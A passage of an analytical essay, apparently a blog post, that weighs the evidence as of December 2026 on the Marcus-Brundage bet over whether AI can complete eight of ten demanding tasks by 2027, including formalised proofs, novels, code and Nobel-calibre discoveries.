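| Other seven certain, books and screenplays succeed or fail together | 70% |
| Other seven at 95% each, all independent | 73% |
| Other seven certain, all three succeed or fail together | 91% |

Correlation hurts him in these cases because he needs just one success, and he is more likely to get one from three independent tasks than from three that succeed or fail together. Across all ten tasks, correlation can help him. If each task had a 70% chance, Brundage would have a 38% chance of winning if the tasks were independent, but a 70% chance if all ten succeeded or failed together, as they roughly might if everything depended on whether AI kept improving at the same pace. Both figures are below the 91% he needs. Whatever the correlation, a 91% chance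 of at least eight successes requires an expected number of successes of at least 8 × 10/11, or about 7.3.

So Brundage had to be very confident about the ordinary and expert tasks and fairly optimistic about at least one kind of prize-level work within three years. If the bet had required only seven tasks, he could have ignored the prizes. One reader offered to join Marcus's side even at a threshold of seven or six, so Brundage might have found someone to accept an easier bet.

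### Twenty papers out of twenty

The proofs task is one of the seven Brundage probably needs to win, and the one that changed most after the announcement. The amendment that followed Litt's objections requires 20 successes out of 20, on papers from different areas of mathematics. Their proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions in existing libraries of formal mathematics. A paper may also qualify if no more than *N* additional pages of other papers connect it to such libraries.

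The libraries matter because a computer cannot check a statement about an object that nobody has defined. Min, He and colleagues point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that formalisers need a web of axioms, definitions and lemmas before they can state the theorem they care about. Under the original wording, an AI might have had to build an entire branch of mathematics before translating a ten-page paper, whereas under the amendment it mostly has to translate. The amended version is a more sensible test of whether AI can follow a mathematician's argument, but it leaves out much of what makes formalisation laborious.

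The amendment is presented as a softening, but requiring 20 out of 20 is still severe. If each paper is an independent trial, an AI needs a 96.6% success rate per paper to have an even chance of a perfect score, and 99.5% to have about a 90% chance. It may do better than this, because a program such as Lean rejects a faulty proof at once and the AI can try again. If the $1 million covers the whole task, that is $50,000 of computing per paper, enough for many attempts. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, so somebody would still have to do that by hand.

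The terms don't specify who picks the papers or whether "existing" libraries are those of 2024 or those of 2027, and more papers qualify as libraries grow. *N* was still "TBA" in June 2026. A small *N* keeps the test close to pure translation, which suits Brundage, while a large one would bring back some of the theory-building that the amendment was meant to remove. The two men could have picked a number at the start without knowing whom it would help. Now they would be negotiating over one-tenth of the bet, although the judges have the final say.

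### A higher bar than general intelligence

The new bet includes four of the five tests from 2022 but sets a much higher threshold. The offer to Musk required three of the five. A single system that could follow films, understand novels and write the code would have met that threshold, but would still be five tasks short of a win for Brundage. If a system did everything on the new list except the three prize-level tasks, it would pass four of the 2022 tests, but Brundage would still lose.

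Many readers thought that this set the bar too high. One said that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book, that the prize-level tasks verged on superintelligence, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. A reader had already complained that the 2022 tests described superhuman intelligence, since almost nobody writes 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Marcus acknowledged in September 2026 that some of the ten tasks are "within the reach only of exceptional humans". By comparison, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, who can follow a film and learn a video game but is very unlikely to win a Nobel prize.

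This criticism seems right if the ten tasks are meant to define AGI. The prize-level tasks come from the list Marcus wrote in reply to Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any one human, which is a much stronger claim than AGI. The criticism is less convincing if it means the bet was unfair to Brundage. He had forecast AI that exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain, and writing books and making discoveries are cognitive domains, so the AI he forecast should be able to pass a test that only exceptional humans pass.

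Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of the generality in AGI, but they did not make it the definition. This leaves open whether a system that completed only six or seven would also be general, so Marcus could win the bet without showing that AGI has not arrived.

Eight successes would be good evidence because the tasks are so varied. A narrow system seems unlikely to be able to write legal briefs, follow films, master unfamiliar games and formalise proofs. But a system could reach eight while failing at films and video games, which most teenagers manage, and none of the tasks resembles an ordinary job. One reader proposed adding a month of an IT department's work with no human help, including answering colleagues' questions, installing updates and planning for updates that go wrong.

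## How the tasks stand in December 2026

Days after signing the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI had reliably solved none. Taylor later judged him correct, since AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not four of the ten. The prediction was safe, because any score from zero to four would have made it true.

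On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not go through the tasks one by one. He pointed out that AI still makes things up and can't write Pulitzer-worthy novels. These are good reasons to fail it on several tasks, but they have little bearing on games or proofs.

### Films, novels and games

AI is probably closer to passing the novel test than any of the other tasks for ordinary adults. A fair trial would be easy to run. Readers could write questions about a novel published after the model's training, and judges could mark the model's answers alongside other readers' answers. Nobody seems to have published such a trial on the bet's terms, so Taylor's "perhaps" is based on general impressions of what models can do.

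The film task is harder to judge because it includes knowing when to laugh, for which there is no standard test. The available evidence from 2026 is about making videos. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by a researcher at the evaluation group METR, scored ten January forecasts in mid-August and found no convincing example of AI turning a one-paragraph prompt into a coherent four-minute story with two characters. The best examples were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. This counts only slightly against AI on the film task, since most people who can follow a film could not make one.

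There is more evidence on video games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over months, and its Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. But both games are decades old and have many guides online, whereas the bet requires AI to learn almost any new game within hours and solve original puzzles in it. Results were weaker on *Slay the Spire*, a card game that demands planning. Agents using software built for that game won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up. A judge could reasonably conclude that AI can learn some games, but would need a trial on many unfamiliar ones to conclude that it can learn "almost any".

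### Briefs, obituaries and code

For legal briefs, avoiding invented cases is probably the easier half of the task, because a system with access to a legal database can look up every case it cites. Without such a check, if one citation in a thousand is invented, about 3% of briefs with 30 citations will contain at least one invented case. Lawyers could judge whether the briefs are cogent and persuasive by comparing AI briefs with human ones without knowing which were which.

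Obituaries are harder to check, because no database lists every fact about a person's life. However, Marcus and Brundage ruled out only hallucinations "that aren't grounded in reliable sources", so a system that repeats a newspaper's mistake should still pass. Neither task has a well-known public test that matches the bet, and Marcus's general complaint that AI makes things up doesn't show how often a carefully built system would do so.

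A trial at Epoch AI in 2026 shows how this problem affects code. A researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reproduce an interactive web interface for a complex economic model. The interface it produced worked, but had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at the first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. The result is discouraging for Brundage, but the researcher deliberately made only an everyday effort, and the bet's budget allows a much greater one.

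Software benchmarks are more encouraging, though they usually measure something less than reliability. The blog Planned Obsolescence explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it. The best-known version of its "time horizon" is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. By early March, progress on that measure had made the blog's January forecast look too conservative. But succeeding half the time would not meet the requirement to write bug-free code "reliably".

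Even Lean has had bugs. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, and experts had used and examined it for years. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found a short spike of them in the kernel and similar checkers. He responded by creating a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. This is about as close to bug-free as software gets, and it is possible because a proof checker's job has an exact definition. A non-expert describing an app in ordinary language can't supply such a definition, so the judges will have to decide which faults count as bugs.

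### Books and screenplays

AI looks furthest from success on the books and screenplays. *Planned Obsolescence* described AI agents' writing in August as still poor, and said this might stop them from getting their own mathematical results into a top journal by the end of the year. AI could probably produce a visual novel, a simple game told mostly through text, as good as the trashiest ones on sale. It clearly could not produce ten hours of interactive fiction as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, one of the post's benchmarks. Neither is the standard a Pulitzer jury uses, but a system that can't meet the second is unlikely to write a book that wins the prize.

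If AI fails at both books and screenplays, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight other tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discoveries. The recent results in mathematics are relevant to two of those eight, the proofs and the discoveries.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the 20 papers

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, had proved the theorem in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents worked for about eleven days and followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean code, the statement of the theorem.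 The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked whether they were true as written, and proved them. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

Anthropic published the Fermat proof two days after Marcus wrote "approximately zero", so he could not have taken it into account. The proof is strong evidence that AI can do the formalisation task, because the agents had to build much of the theory themselves, while the amended test uses only papers that rest almost entirely on existing libraries. The result is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that built the software used to coordinate the agents.

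In another respect, the agents had an easier job than the bet might require. They could prove Fermat's theorem by any route, and they proved several deep results only in the special cases they needed. At one step they used an argument from 1977 where, by Claude's account, people usually cite one from 1978. This still proves the theorem, but a judge who wants the proof *in the paper* translated would have to check how far an AI's proof departs from it.

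The cost seems manageable. Anthropic reported that the Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, from a general-purpose internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At that model's price of $50 per million output tokens, the output would cost about $300,000, and the text the agents read would add to that. Split evenly among the 20 papers, the bet's $1 million would buy a billion output tokens for each, a sixth of what the Fermat run used. The coordinating software may have taken more than ten person-weeks to build, but judges would have good reason not to count it as tailoring because it is a general tool for formalisation.

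A mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem thought the result showed how much formalisation can now do but nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. For this task, Brundage needs only the point about formalisation.

In a separate project from the Fermat proof, about 30,000 agents running on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, formalised a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics within a week. The book has more than 500 pages, and the agents produced 130,000 lines of Lean. Textbooks usually spell out more steps than research papers do, so this is weaker evidence about the 20 papers than the page count suggests.

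These results make it likely that AI could pass the 20-paper test within the budget, but they don't prove it. Each project was a single large success, one in number theory and the other in algebraic combinatorics, while the test requires a perfect score across different areas. Someone could find out fairly cheaply by choosing 20 papers and running the trial, but nobody seems to have done so.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the Nobel task

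The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his and Claude's proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November 2026. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

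The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but the judges would still have to decide whether it is a "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, though few results in any science are more famous. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps their hardest mental endeavour.

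"Paradigm-shifting" is harder to judge. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect its solution to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to know yet whether it contains either. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The judges should have a better idea by 2028, when mathematicians will have had a year to study the proof.

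The task also allows "little or no human involvement", and Marcus's objection is most persuasive here. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone. A brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought AGI would not have needed him. He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and introduced no new techniques that he knew of. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted the page count was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages.

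Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives Claude a much larger role. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches, one of them new, that already worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right version of the full problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example involves theta lifts, a tool from number theory that the proof uses in a long chain. For a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge expected to astonish mathematicians. Singal (2026) concluded in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that Alpöge had given Claude more credit than he gave himself.

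Even so, Marcus is right about the bet's wording. Choosing the approach and steering towards it is more than a little involvement, whoever did the harder part afterwards. Brundage could point out that the terms allow ten person-weeks for each task, and that Alpöge's timeline, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, covers less than six weeks. But the ten person-weeks make more sense as time for setting up a system. If an expert could spend all of them guiding the discovery, the words "little or no" would hardly limit human involvement.

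Marcus's further claim, that AI could not have done it without Alpöge, is harder to establish, because nobody has published the same attempt without him. An earlier result shows how much Claude could do with less help. Anthropic described in August how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself while he mostly sent encouragement. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum proportion of the relevant zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

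The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at the price used above for the Fermat run. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Many judges would accept that as little human involvement, but few would call an improved bound Nobel-calibre. Brundage needs a system that can do Nobel-calibre work with little human involvement by the end of 2027, and the two results make that more plausible than it was when he signed.

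Marcus also stressed that the Riemann proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people had spent years building. The bet does not forbid tools, so this dependence should not count against AI on either mathematical task, but it is a good reason to doubt that similar discoveries will soon follow in biology, where no program can confirm a hypothesis overnight. Marcus also compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and had little effect on anything else. This argument is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Anthropic used a general-purpose model for Fermat, and Claude also plays games and writes software.

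### Why the scores differ

Marcus's count of "approximately zero" covers tasks AI "has solved", but the bet's judges must decide what would be feasible within the budget. The table below applies both standards to the evidence so far. The last column is a guess at how a fairly generous judge would rule on trials that nobody has run.

| Task | Public demonstration that meets the wording? | Feasible within the budget? |
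|---|---|---|
| Films | No | Probably, on thin evidence |
| Novels | Perhaps | Very likely |
| Biographies and obituaries | No | Probably |
| New video games | No | Doubtful |
| Legal briefs | No | Probably |
| 10,000 lines of bug-free code | No | Depends on the meaning of "bug-free" |
| Pulitzer-calibre books | No | No |
| Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | No |
| Nobel-calibre discoveries | No, because of Alpöge's guidance | Doubtful |
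| Formalised proofs | Not on 20 papers | Likely |

Marcus's score is still about right by the first standard. By the second, AI would pass five tasks, and three more would be in doubt. Brundage would then need all three to win, unless AI becomes able to write great books or screenplays in the next thirteen months.

Reliability accounts for more of the disagreement. AI companies tend to announce their best results and rarely say how many attempts failed. Marcus pays more attention to the mistakes that ordinary users still see. Both kinds of evidence are accurate, and for most of the tasks the judges must decide how much the failures matter.

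Judges can also disagree about the same evidence. Planned Obsolescence used two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to help with its scoring. Asked whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, Fable answered that this had probably already happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol answered that it probably hadn't. Planned Obsolescence leaned towards Sol's answer but settled on "unclear". It was more generous on mathematics, ruling that AI had beaten the forecast about a publishable paper "in spirit", although it was unclear whether AI could write the paper as well as find the proof.

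Marcus has had a similar argument about his own record. At the start of 2025, he judged all seven of his main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for OpenAI's o3. A critic he had asked for an assessment gave him 3.25 out of 7, but thought 4 or even 5 was arguable. For example, Marcus had predicted seven to ten GPT-4-level models, and the critic counted more than 20.

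They disagreed most about his prediction of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". The critic marked it false because 2024 had brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another reader defended Marcus because OpenAI had released no GPT-5 that year. Marcus called the assessment uncharitable and said that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when practically everyone thought it was imminent. He has the better case here, since the prediction itself mentions GPT-5. But "massive advance" is loose enough for each side to score in its own favour, as are "modest lasting corporate adoption", another of the seven predictions, and "engaging" and "Pulitzer-caliber" in the bet.

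### What the forecasting sites expected

The Metaculus forecasters who gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025 of winning his bet with Brundage also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of his five 2029 tasks before 2030. They gave 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. These figures are compatible because the Brundage bet has an earlier deadline, a higher threshold and the prize-level tasks. Traders on Manifold were a little more cautious about 2029, giving 83% for the proofs and 80% for the code under that site's own rules.

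All of these figures predate the Fermat proof, and forecasters have since badly underestimated AI in mathematics. Just before Alpöge's announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, and in July it was still in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. Underestimating AI in the same way may have made Brundage's 17% too low, at least for the proofs and discoveries. The error in mathematics is much weaker evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's chances of writing a Pulitzer-calibre book.
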